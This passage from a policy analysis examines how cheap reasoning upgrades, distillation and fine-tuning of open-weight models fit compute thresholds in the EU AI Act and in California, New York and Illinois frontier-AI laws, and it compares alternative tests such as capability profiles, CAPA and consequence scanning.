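Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a way to compare what an upgrade costs with what it achieves. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is how many times more training compute a model would have needed to improve by the same amount without the upgrade. The calculation has four steps:

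1. Measure how well a model trained with compute C performs without the upgrade.
2. Measure how well it performs with the upgrade.
3. Estimate the compute C′ at which a model without the upgrade would match the upgraded one.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Google's PaLM models provide a simple example. Prompting the 62-billion-parameter version to reason step by step improved its scores on two school mathematics tests more than moving to the 540-billion-parameter version did. Google had trained both on 780 billion tokens, so their training compute differs only by the ratio of their sizes:

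540 ÷ 62 ≈ 9

On these tests, the prompt improved performance about as much as using nine times the pretraining compute would. By the usual formula, that is an increase from about 2.9 × 10^23 to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The prompt required no training compute, but the longer answers took up to ten times as much compute to generate.

Davidson and colleagues applied the method to published results for other techniques, some of which need fine-tuning. The table shows a selection.

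| Technique | Fine-tuning, as a share of pretraining compute | Compute-equivalent gain | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | None | About 9 on two school mathematics tests | Up to 10 times more |
| Toolformer, trained to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | About 0.1% | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation | Unchanged |
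| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 answers | About 0.05% | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 200 times more |
| Training a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 2.5% | About 10 on a range of tests | Unchanged |
| Training on carefully cleaned technical text | About 10% | About 5 on science and technical tests; over 67 on mathematics | Unchanged |

None of these techniques uses as much as a third of the original model's training compute. Fine-tuning Toolformer took about 10^19 FLOP, while training its base model had taken 1.5 × 10^22, so it was about 500 times below the one-third criterion. On some tests it beat GPT-3, which had used about 20 times as much training compute. But Davidson and colleagues found that larger gains tended to come with more fine-tuning or more computation per answer.

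The measure is limited because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and many of their figures are lower bounds based on whichever larger models had published scores. A gain also applies only to the test used. Extra pretraining usually improves a model at almost everything, while learning to use a calculator improves it at arithmetic. A gain of 20 on one test therefore isn't equivalent to 20 times more pretraining overall. Toolformer, for example, didn't improve at translation.

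Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025, applied the idea to reasoning training. The researchers fitted a curve relating training compute to scores for OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much compute would match o1's score. On GPQA, o1 performed like a version of GPT-4o, its likely base model, with about nine times the pretraining compute. Across several models and tests, the estimated multiplier ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning models had probably used less than 20 per cent more compute than their non-reasoning counterparts.

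Part of this gain comes from thinking longer at answer time. Epoch AI compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and attributed about half of the gain to training and half to the extra thinking. The two effects multiply, so a tenfold gain would be roughly threefold from each. Epoch AI calls the estimates highly uncertain because it had few models to fit the curve to and guessed some of the pairings. It found almost no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks it checked, and the common benchmarks tend to use tasks with easily verified answers, where reasoning training works best.

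Epoch AI lacked the data to estimate compute-equivalent gains for the Qwen family, but Venhoff and colleagues' scores allow a rough calculation. On MATH500, the pretrained Qwen2.5 models scored 27.3 per cent at 0.5 billion parameters, 39.1 at 1.5 billion, 63.9 at 7 billion and 61.1 at 32 billion. Reinforcement learning raised the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 36.6 and the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 58.6. If Alibaba pretrained every size on the same number of tokens, interpolating between the sizes gives compute-equivalent gains of about 2.4 and 3.4 for these two models. Reinforcement learning raised the 7-billion-parameter model to 87.6, well above the pretrained 32-billion-parameter model, so its gain was at least 4.6. The scores give no upper bound for that gain, because no pretrained model in the family scored as high and the 32-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion-parameter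 one.

These estimates show that the compute spent on a modification can be a poor measure of how much it changes the model. A modifier who continued pretraining with slightly more than a third of the original model's compute would meet the EU criterion, but the compute-equivalent gain would be only about 1.33. Eight such increases in a row would be needed to reach a gain of 10, the central estimate for reasoning models, which probably needed less than 20 per cent more compute.

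## How do other laws count the fine-tuning of an existing model?

California, New York and Illinois add the computation used for fine-tuning to the base model's total and compare the sum with a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations, whereas the EU's one-third criterion counts only the computation used for the modification. Someone who put a $9 adapter on a very large open model would probably not become a regulated developer in any of the three states. That depends more on a few words in the laws about who used the computation than on the threshold.

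### A running total

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model (*California SB 53 September 2025*, AGORA archive of AI laws, 2025).

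New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended definitions, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), match California's almost word for word. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same wording for fine-tuning. Illinois's governor signed the bill on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

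The law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that later training can now push a model over the threshold even if pretraining did not. But the effect of a run depends on how close the base model already was. A run that added 2 per cent to a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations would take it past 10^26, while a run that doubled the compute of a model at 4 × 10^25 would not. When an outsider does the training, the second run would meet the EU criterion and the first would not.

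Most open models are far below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so a modifier would need another 6.2 × 10^25 to reach it, which would cost about $43 million at Heim and Koessler's optimistic prices. Cursor's Composer 2 seems to exceed the EU criterion ninefold, but it probably isn't a frontier model in California. If its base, Kimi K2.5, supplied a quarter of the total compute, Moonshot would have had to pretrain Kimi on about 130 trillion tokens for Composer 2 to reach 10^26 FLOP, and the Commission's examples go no higher than 36 trillion.

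Tina's $8 run used at most 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP. Adding that to a model trained with 10^26 FLOP raises the total by less than a millionth. Cumulative counting can catch a developer who splits a very large training run into stages, but a cheap upgrade will almost never push a model over the threshold.

### Whose computation is it?

When the base model is already above 10^26, the adapted copy is also a frontier model, because the total includes the original training run. The question is then whether the person who trained the adapter is its "frontier developer".

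In California and New York, a frontier developer is someone who has trained or begun training a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the threshold requires. The natural reading is that this person must have used 10^26 operations themselves, so someone who downloads a model and spends $9 fine-tuning it would not qualify.

But the same sentence refers to the definition of a frontier model for the amount of computing power required, and that definition includes the original training run. A regulator could argue that a modifier takes on the base model's total along with its weights. Then anyone who fine-tuned such a model, however slightly, would become a frontier developer, because neither state sets a minimum size for the modification. Legislators are very unlikely to have intended this, since one of the aims in California's findings is to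 avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

The narrow reading also has a gap. Suppose one company trains an open model with 7 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds 4 × 10^25. The result is a frontier model, but neither company has used 10^26 operations, so the model may have no frontier developer. The second company would be well over the EU threshold, because it used 57 per cent of the original model's compute.

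Illinois defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model, or begins to, "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for one. This also seems to mean the person's own computing power, though less clearly, since the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lacks the words "has used". The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315*, which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed in May 2026, addressed outsiders directly. An unaffiliated person who made a modified version would have been a frontier developer if that person met the definition "with respect to that modified or derivative version". The enacted law omits this sentence, which would not have settled much because it relied on the same definition.

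If a court did adopt the wide reading, the duties for a hobbyist would be modest. In all three states, the heaviest duties, such as a published safety framework and assessments of catastrophic risk, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller frontier developer has to do three main things:

- publish a short report on the model, covering matters such as its release date, languages and intended uses, before making it available to others
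- report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

Someone who kept the adapted model for personal use would not need to publish the report.

These laws also contain a test for modifications that doesn't mention compute. A frontier developer must publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified version" of its frontier model. Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide when a change is big enough to require one. A cheap reasoning upgrade could qualify, but only if its maker was already a frontier developer. The company also largely sets the standard for itself.

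According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If some of those have open weights, the uncertainty over the wording will start to matter to the people who fine-tune them.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to update the law's definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. Those criteria favour a test based on compute over any test of what the finished model can do.

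### SB 1047 and New York's lost distillation clause

Two earlier texts dealt with derived models more explicitly. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a fine-tuned version of a covered model was itself a covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

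That figure, 3 × 10^25 operations, is 30 per cent of the smallest covered model's compute. This is close to the EU's third, but it did not change with the size of the base model. Tina's run used about a millionth of that compute. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, explain that a copy fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations would have been a "covered model derivative". So SB 1047, unlike its successor, had a category for copies upgraded with little compute. But the fine-tuning rule applied only if the base model was already covered, so a developer could apparently have avoided it by fine-tuning a model from below the threshold for covered models to above it.

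A May 2024 draft of SB 1047 also covered any model trained with enough computation that one could reasonably expect it to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The final version dropped this provision. In his veto message, Newsom questioned whether regulation should be based on cost and computation rather than a system's actual risks.

Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes an original definition in New York's RAISE Act that counted a model as a frontier model if it was distilled from another frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. Cooley reports that the amendment removed this clause along with the general cost threshold for frontier models, and the final definitions don't mention distillation.

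Losing the clause makes no difference to cheap upgrades, which cost far less than $5 million. The original law also applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. The clause would have mattered for a leading company that sold a small model distilled from its largest one.

The table summarises how each text treats a $9 adapter on an open model that is already above the threshold.

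| Law | How it treats modifications | Is the modifier a regulated developer? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Adds fine-tuning to the base model's compute | Probably not, because the person must have "used" 10^26 operations |
| RAISE Act, New York, as amended | The same | Probably not, for the same reason |
| SB 315, Illinois | The same | Probably not, though the wording is less clear |
| RAISE Act, as first signed | Covers distilled models that cost over $5 million | No, because the developer must have spent over $100 million |
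| SB 1047, California, vetoed | Covers fine-tuning of a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations | No, the copy is only a "derivative" |

### Closing the loopholes

Pistillo and Villalobos wrote before any of the three state laws had passed, when the main American threshold was the 10^26 figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which has since been revoked. The order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. A developer could therefore keep training a model just below the threshold, call the extra work fine-tuning, and possibly escape the duties that would apply to an equally capable model trained from scratch. They identify four techniques that can raise capability without raising the counted compute: extensive fine-tuning, reuse of an existing model, enlargement of an existing model, and extra computation when the model answers.

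The EU AI Act counts fine-tuning towards its systemic-risk threshold, but Pistillo and Villalobos don't recommend simply copying it. They object that the Act's word "cumulative" might include every small run, and that regulators could not track these runs. Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama at the end of 2024. Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute, whether in one run or several combined.

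The 15 per cent comes from a 2022 study of scaling in language models, known as the Chinchilla paper. In its data, the loss varied by about 1 per cent by chance, so a drop of about 2 per cent was needed for 95 per cent confidence that a model had improved. Loss fell with compute raised to the power 0.15, which gives the necessary increase in compute:

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is 14.4 per cent, which the authors round up. The calculation covers only the extra pretraining needed to detectably improve text prediction, whereas the upgrades described earlier detectably improved reasoning with far less than 1 per cent. Pistillo and Villalobos assume that fine-tuning rarely adds general capabilities, but they acknowledge as an exception a training method that greatly improved a model's results using 0.1 to 1 per cent of the model's pretraining compute.

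Their rule would cover some projects that the EU criterion misses, such as one on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, at roughly 25 per cent of the pretraining compute. Adding runs together would also stop a chain of modifiers from avoiding the rule by each staying just under the limit. Cheap upgrades would still not be covered, since it would take about 900 runs the size of Tina's to reach 15 per cent of the original model's compute.

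The 15 per cent floor might be more useful for deciding who is responsible. A state could make modifiers take on the base model's total only if they exceeded the floor. That would cover the company that added 4 × 10^25 operations in the example above, but not the hobbyist.

**Distillation and other reuse.** The paper proposes two remedies. One is to regulate any model whose teacher is above the threshold, whatever the student's own compute. The other is to divide the threshold by ten for models that learned from an existing one, giving 10^25 operations in the United States and 10^24 FLOP in the EU.

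The second remedy would produce a strange result for s1. Its base model probably took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, below the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Training it on another model's traces, which cost $21, would lower the threshold to 10^24 and leave s1 at more than three times that limit. Tina, whose base was also distilled, would remain below the limit at about 1.7 × 10^23. In both cases, the outcome depends on the base model's training compute, not on how much the upgrade improved it.

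The tenfold figure is also rough. Pistillo and Villalobos describe it as an upper estimate, and their evidence mixes savings in compute with reductions in model size. One of their charts shows the best distilled models using 60 per cent less compute, a 2.5-fold saving, while another example shows a 50-fold saving.

Regulating by the teacher's compute is the only remedy for reuse that could cover a cheap upgrade of any size. It requires knowing how the teacher was made, and neither the modifier nor a foreign regulator could easily find that out for the Gemini model that produced s1's traces. R1, the teacher of Tina's base model, was probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, judging by the chip-hours DeepSeek reported for a related model. Two students trained on equally good traces could therefore be subject to different legal duties. Pistillo and Villalobos argue that enforcement would be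 manageable because fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above 10^24 FLOP. But many more organisations can train on the outputs of such models, and Pistillo and Villalobos concede that the number of developers using these techniques could grow significantly.

A developer can enlarge a finished model by adding untrained parameters and then train the larger version, which saves 20 to 76 per cent of the compute. The paper proposes halving the thresholds for such models, or cutting them by a factor of five to be cautious. A LoRA adapter also adds new parameters to a trained model, so legislators who adopted this proposal would need to specify whether adapters count. Otherwise a tiny adapter could make a model subject to the lower threshold.

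Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting answer-time computation, the remedy closest to what reasoning models do. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal computation per answer can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. They would add the equivalent training compute to the training total.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as normal. The paper puts the normal amount at about 10^11 operations for a model trained with 10^24, rising with the square root of training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B that gives about 6 × 10^11, slightly less than the compute needed to generate one token, so almost any complete answer would exceed it.

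The model Tina started from has a baseline of about 4 × 10^10 operations, and a 3,000-token solution takes 9 × 10^12, about 220 times as many. By the paper's conversion, the model's training total would rise from 1.7 × 10^23 to 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's systemic-risk threshold. It would exceed the threshold even before the $9 fine-tuning, because DeepSeek had already taught it to write long solutions. The paper calls its worked example purely illustrative and admits that regulators would struggle to monitor the hundreds of models above 10^23 FLOP. Open weights add another obstacle, because whoever runs the model decides how long it thinks, and neither the original developer nor the modifier can know that length in advance.

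## What could a rule measure instead of fine-tuning compute?

A rule could measure how much a modification changes a model's behaviour, what new risks it creates, or how well the modified model does on capability tests. Any of these could in principle detect a cheap reasoning upgrade. But the main proposals don't set the thresholds needed to decide actual cases, and all of them require more of a modifier than estimating training compute does.

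### Comparing what two models can do

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to measure how much a modification changes a model. The researchers wrote it as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, and their views are not the Commission's. They see no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one, so they leave the thresholds to policymakers.

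They prefer to compare the two models' capability profiles. A tester gives both models a large set of questions, each labelled by how heavily it draws on four broad abilities: attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. A model's level in an ability is the difficulty at which it gets about half of the questions right. The distance between two models is the sum of the absolute differences between their levels. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, a related proposal, uses the same four abilities to decide whether a model is general-purpose.

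Suppose a chat model is at level 3 in all four abilities. An upgrade raises its quantitative and logical reasoning to 4 and its abstraction to 3.3, and lowers its comprehension to 2.9. Then:

distance = 1 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0 = 1.4

If the regulator's threshold were 1, the upgraded model would count as new. Pacchiardi and colleagues chose the sum over the largest single change because the sum includes every ability and adds up over successive modifications. If someone else then raised the model's reasoning from 4 to 4.5, the distance from the original chat model would grow to 1.9. A regulator who always compared with the original model could therefore catch a chain of small modifications, which the one-third criterion can miss. The distances add up only if later changes don't reverse earlier ones.

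A measure that ignores whether skills improved or declined also counts changes that make a model worse, for example by compressing it or removing dangerous knowledge. Pacchiardi and colleagues stress that removing skills is much easier than adding them, so a threshold low enough to detect modest improvements might mostly catch models that got worse. A regulator interested in upgrades could count only the gains.

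For most modifiers the tests would be extra work, because the Commission uses training compute to judge whether a model is general-purpose. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe the burden of directly measuring behaviour as moderate but don't give a cost.

### Comparing individual answers

Two models can have the same capability profile and still answer many questions differently. To detect this, Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a measure called Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement, or CAPA, which compares two models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions:

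CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is how often the models choose the same option, including the same wrong one. Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same scores would agree if they spread their mistakes evenly across the wrong options. A CAPA of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

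Take ten questions with four options each. The original model gets five right, and two different upgrades each get seven right, so chance agreement is the same for both:

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.40

- Upgrade A keeps all five of the original's correct answers and corrects two mistakes. On two of the other three questions it repeats the original's wrong answer. The models agree on seven questions out of ten, and CAPA is (0.7 − 0.4) ÷ 0.6 = 0.5.
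- Upgrade B keeps only three of the original's correct answers, gets four other questions right and never repeats a wrong answer. The models agree on three questions, and CAPA is (0.3 − 0.4) ÷ 0.6 ≈ −0.17.

The upgrades would score equally on an ordinary benchmark, but B behaves much less like the original. A regulator using CAPA would treat a model as new if its agreement with the original fell below a set level.

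The full version of CAPA uses the probabilities that the models give to each option, which makes a threshold harder to set. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 70 per cent and each of the three others 10 per cent on every question, its observed agreement with an exact copy of itself is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52. Chance agreement is also 0.52, so CAPA is 0, as if the models were unrelated. A regulator would have to measure the original against itself first and look for a drop from that score.

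Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend reading the probabilities that a model gives to option labels, such as A or B. If a tester reads them straight after the question, the model has no chance to reason, and most of a reasoning upgrade's effect might not show. Contest problems such as AIME's have no option labels to read. An extension of CAPA covers such questions, but its developers didn't test it.

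Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability profiles because a set of questions large enough to represent a general-purpose model's behaviour would be impractical. CAPA would suit a regulator who cared about one field, such as biology, and could choose questions from that field.

### Predicting the change from the training run

Testing every modified model would be slow, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also suggest predicting the change in behaviour from facts about how the modifier made it. These could include the cost, the computation, the amount and variety of data, the number of parameters changed and the features of any teacher model. Someone would first have to find out which of them work, by repeating five steps for each common method of modification:

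1. Choose the measurable features of the method.
2. Design experiments that vary those features systematically.
3. Run the experiments on several base models.
4. Measure how far each model's capability profile moved.
5. If the features predict the movement well enough, convert the threshold for capability profiles into a threshold for the features.

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest starting with the few methods that account for most modified models, among them LoRA fine-tuning and distillation. In their example, a researcher would compress three older models, including GPT-2 and a 7-billion-parameter Llama, to 8, 6 and 4 bits per parameter and measure how the profiles change. They did not run the experiments themselves.

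For reasoning upgrades, compute alone would probably fail at step 5, because the starting model and the quality of the traces seemed to matter more than compute in the experiments described earlier. A formula that included the starting model's scores and trace quality might do better, but a regulator would have to measure both, so it would save much less work. The calibration would also go out of date whenever developers found a more efficient training method.

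The protocol leaves out upgrades that don't change the model. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat better prompts, tools and different ways of sampling answers as changes to the surrounding system, so the software that added "Wait" to s1's reasoning would not count.

### Adding a risk check to the compute threshold

Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose keeping the one-third criterion and adding a check for new risks. They call this the compute and consequence scanning test. It works as follows:

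1. The modifier compares the computation used with a third of the original's. If it is higher, the modifier counts as a provider unless there is extensive evidence that the modification is not substantial.
2. Whatever the result, the modifier carries out a consequence scan, a structured review of how the change could affect everyone concerned. If it reveals a major new or increased risk, the modifier becomes a provider even if the computation was tiny.
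3. The type of risk determines the duties. A systemic risk triggers the safety duties of Article 55, while other relevant risks trigger only the documentation, copyright and similar duties.

The scan comes from failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by how severe, how frequent and how hard to detect they are. In Hacker and Holweg's examples, fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data usually raises no major concern, but fine-tuning on hate speech does. Even a system that only looks up documents could fail the scan if the documents came from a nuclear oversight agency.

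Hacker and Holweg, commenting on the Commission's consultation draft, value the one-third criterion because it is clear and makes compliance predictable. They concede that a third may seem too high, since very few modifications would reach it, but think a high threshold is justifiable if a consequence scan is always done as well. They object to using compute as the only test because even minimal fine-tuning can make a model behave harmfully in unexpected ways.

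That objection also weakens Hacker and Holweg's own proposal. If the harm is unexpected, a review of the training data and the intended use may not reveal it. They acknowledge that properly detecting a change in risk takes statistical testing, which would be onerous for modifiers. The scan takes less work because it relies on judgement, but two careful modifiers could reach different conclusions about the same upgrade. The people best placed to do the scan also benefit from finding nothing. For small firms, Hacker and Holweg suggest a simpler route, which is to scan, follow codes of conduct and fill in template documents.

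### Testing capability directly

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a response to the Commission's 2025 consultation, argues that capability evaluations are the best way to assess a model. It accepts compute as the most practical measure for now, because benchmarks saturate quickly and have no standard method. It proposes capability tests as an optional alternative, and also asks the Commission to raise the systemic-risk threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP.

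A test would have to be compulsory to catch low-compute upgrades. Their makers are already below the compute threshold, so they would have no reason to take an optional test that might bring them under the rule. The only modifiers to take it would be those who had used a lot of compute and wanted to show that their model had barely improved.

The response describes a possible template from the third draft of the Code of Practice, a voluntary code for providers. The draft would have spared developers from repeating their safety work on a model derived from a systemic-risk model that had already been through the process. One condition was that the derived model score no higher than the original, beyond a negligible margin, on any leading test of general capability. The respondent wanted to require this only for a majority of categories, such as scientific and mathematical reasoning, software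 engineering, and planning and tool use.

Lawmakers could make parity a trigger by treating anyone whose modified model fails it as a provider. They could also allow some improvement first, perhaps measured as compute-equivalent gain so that it has the same unit as the one-third criterion. The European Commission has left room for such tests in its guidelines, where it calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and says it will keep looking for other criteria that small developers could apply easily. It may also use benchmarks in future to decide whether a model is general-purpose.

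For now, benchmark results mainly help providers who want to leave the strictest category. A provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP can submit actual or forecast scores to show that the model is not among the most advanced, but the burden of proof is on the provider.

### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk if it matches the most advanced ones. It applies the criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The extra duties start when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months but has to give new, detailed reasons.

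This power could reach a modified model however little its upgrade cost. However, the Commission would have to examine models one at a time, and people could already have downloaded an open-weight model by the time it acted. The standard also rises as the best models improve, because the Commission doesn't treat "most advanced" as a fixed level, so a small model needs a larger upgrade each year to qualify. Hacker and Holweg criticise this reading because a model could drop out of the category without becoming any safer, and they prefer a fairly stable level of capability.

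More detailed capability criteria don't seem close. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal Commission note seen by the news service MLex. The Commission planned to review the compute threshold in 2026 and gave lower priority to the systemic-risk criteria.

### Which tests would catch a cheap upgrade?

The table applies the proposals to three upgrades described earlier. The verdicts are estimates, because the proposals set no thresholds and nobody has measured these models' capability profiles.

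| Test | Tina, 1.5B, $8 | s1, 32B, $21 | Bondarenko and colleagues' adapter, 7B, about $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third criterion | No | No | No |
| Capability profile | Probably not, as the gain is too small | Depends on the threshold | The likeliest of the three |
| Agreement on individual answers (CAPA) | Depends on the threshold and the questions | The same | The same |
| Prediction from the training run | Not from compute alone | Not from compute alone | Not from compute alone |
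| Compute and consequence scanning | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Parity on every benchmark | Unclear, as the gain is close to the noise | Yes | Yes |
| Parity on a majority of categories | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| Designation | No | No | No |

The capability profile would show two changes from the 7-billion-parameter adapter, much better mathematics and worse short programs. A regulator who counted only gains would measure a smaller change. Pacchiardi and colleagues intend this measure for broad changes, and say a model that improved at only a few specific tasks should not count as new. A reasoning upgrade is somewhere between a broad change and a narrow one, because it mostly affects one of the four abilities, but mathematics, science and programming all draw on that ability.

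The parity tests differ for the same reason. s1 improved at mathematics and science, which belong to one category on the respondent's list, so it would fail a test that required parity on every benchmark but pass one that required parity in a majority of categories.

Whether the upgrade is substantial under Hacker and Holweg's test depends on how a lawyer classifies it. They consider fine-tuning on a small dataset insubstantial unless the scan finds a major risk, and solving competition problems isn't obviously one. But they generally consider reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback substantial, because it changes how a model makes decisions. Tina's rewards came from a program that checked answers, and their categories don't cover that kind of feedback.

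Hacker and Holweg also regard distillation as creating a new model, with full duties. If that covered s1, which was trained on another model's traces, a $21 training run would bring heavier duties than a modification above the one-third criterion, whose maker must document only the change. Hacker and Holweg seem to have in mind a small model trained to imitate a larger one, so a court might not apply the category to s1. The 7-billion-parameter adapter is closer to their description.

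The result would be different again if Alibaba upgraded its own model. Hacker and Holweg argue that higher benchmark scores alone don't generally make a developer's next version a new model, but a change in how it reasons might. Under the final guidelines, Alibaba's upgraded version would remain the same model.

### Who would do the testing?

Testing can cost more than the upgrade. Wang and colleagues paid roughly $1 for one round of tests, so running ten rounds to reduce noise would cost about $10, more than Tina's training. If the cost grows in proportion to the model's size, the same ten rounds on a 32-billion-parameter model would cost about $210, ten times what s1's training cost.

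Testing a modified model costs between $10 and $210 in computing time, so testing the more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama that Hugging Face listed at the end of 2024 would cost roughly $0.8 million to $17 million. A regulator could afford that, but it would also need staff to load the models, check that each one ran properly and deal with disputes. Testing only widely downloaded models would be more practical, but it would miss an unpopular model with a dangerous ability.

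Modifiers who ran the tests themselves could influence the results, for example by limiting how long the model could think in order to avoid provider duties. The handling of a token limit can change a score more than training does, as in the *Budget Internalization* experiments, so a rule would have to fix the prompt, the token limit and the number of repetitions.

Benchmarks also become less informative over time. The adapter that Bondarenko and colleagues trained scored 93 per cent on MATH500, which leaves little room to show further improvement. Harder tests such as AIME have too few problems to measure small gains reliably. The problems and answers are also public, so training on them, even by accident, would make an upgrade look much larger than it was. A regulator could keep a secret set of questions, but then modifiers could not check how the rule would apply to a model before publishing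 it.

Small developers would also lose a number they can calculate before paying for a run. The Commission's guidelines justify using compute on the grounds that so many developers have to assess their models that the conditions must be simple to check. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* similarly said that, of the many European businesses that modify existing models, those making small changes "should not be unduly burdened".

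The existing rule's compute threshold gives less certainty than it appears to, because the formal test is still whether the model has changed significantly. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, notes that this phrase lacks specificity and encourages modifiers to consider their position carefully. If the Commission stated that modifications below some amount of compute never count, small developers would have real certainty, but upgrades that use little compute would be exempt however capable the resulting models were. A capability test could keep most of that certainty by exempting models that score well below open models already available. Developers could check this against published scores.

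## Should the original developer answer for upgrades that anyone can make?

It is reasonable to ask a developer to test an open-weight model with known, cheap upgrades before releasing it, but much harder to justify making the developer responsible for every change others make afterwards. EU rules come close to requiring such tests, but only from providers of the most advanced models. In 2025, OpenAI ran more demanding tests on its gpt-oss models before publishing their weights.

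### What a developer can foresee

The European Commission puts safety duties on anyone who makes a very large modification to a systemic-risk model, partly because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how the risk will change. A developer can more easily foresee the effect of a cheap reasoning upgrade, because the recipe is public, often along with the training data, and the developer has the weights before anyone else. It could apply the upgrade and test the result for dangerous abilities before deciding whether to publish the weights.

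The developer is also better placed to do this than most modifiers. Someone who spends $9 on an adapter is unlikely to know any virologists or professional hackers who could judge whether the model has become dangerous. A single test before release also gives evidence about every copy that people later upgrade in the same way, while checking each copy could mean running tens of thousands of tests.

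The Commission doesn't draw this conclusion in its guidelines, and the conclusion doesn't necessarily follow from their reasoning. A developer who can't foresee the effect of a large modification may be unable to foresee the effect of a small one either. The amount of computation is a poor guide to what a developer can foresee, because a third more pretraining on ordinary text has more predictable effects than a $21 run on a new type of reasoning trace. Whether a developer can foresee an upgrade depends mostly on whether the method is already known when the developer releases the weights.

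The US has a precedent for considering easy modifications when assessing a model. A 2023 executive order, since revoked, covered large models that showed dangerous abilities or "could be easily modified to exhibit" them, as quoted in a draft guide from NIST, the US standards agency. Under that definition, a developer could not treat a model as harmless just because nobody had yet fine-tuned it.

Answering for an upgrade could also mean paying compensation when an upgraded copy causes harm. The Commission's guidelines cover only the AI Act and expressly exclude liability law. The foreseeability argument is much stronger for a duty to test than for open-ended liability, because a developer can test a known upgrade once but can't control who uses the model or why.

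### What the Code of Practice requires

The Commission published the final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) in July 2025. Providers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the Act, and those who don't sign must show it in some other way. Its safety and security chapter applies to systemic-risk models and directly covers elicitation.

Under Appendix 3.2, signatories must use state-of-the-art techniques that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation", that is, the risk that tests miss some of what a model can do. Examples include fine-tuning, better prompts, more computation at answer time and access to tools. Signatories must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" relevant to the risk they are assessing. If such an actor could afford a $21 training run and follow a published recipe, a test that left out such runs would probably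 fall short of this standard.

Read strictly, the word "elicitation" in the appendix might not cover upgrades that add abilities, as distillation does in Venhoff and colleagues' account. But when signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must also leave a safety margin that allows for "capability improvements after the time of assessment". This covers upgrades whether they add abilities or draw out existing ones.

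Several other commitments matter for open weights:

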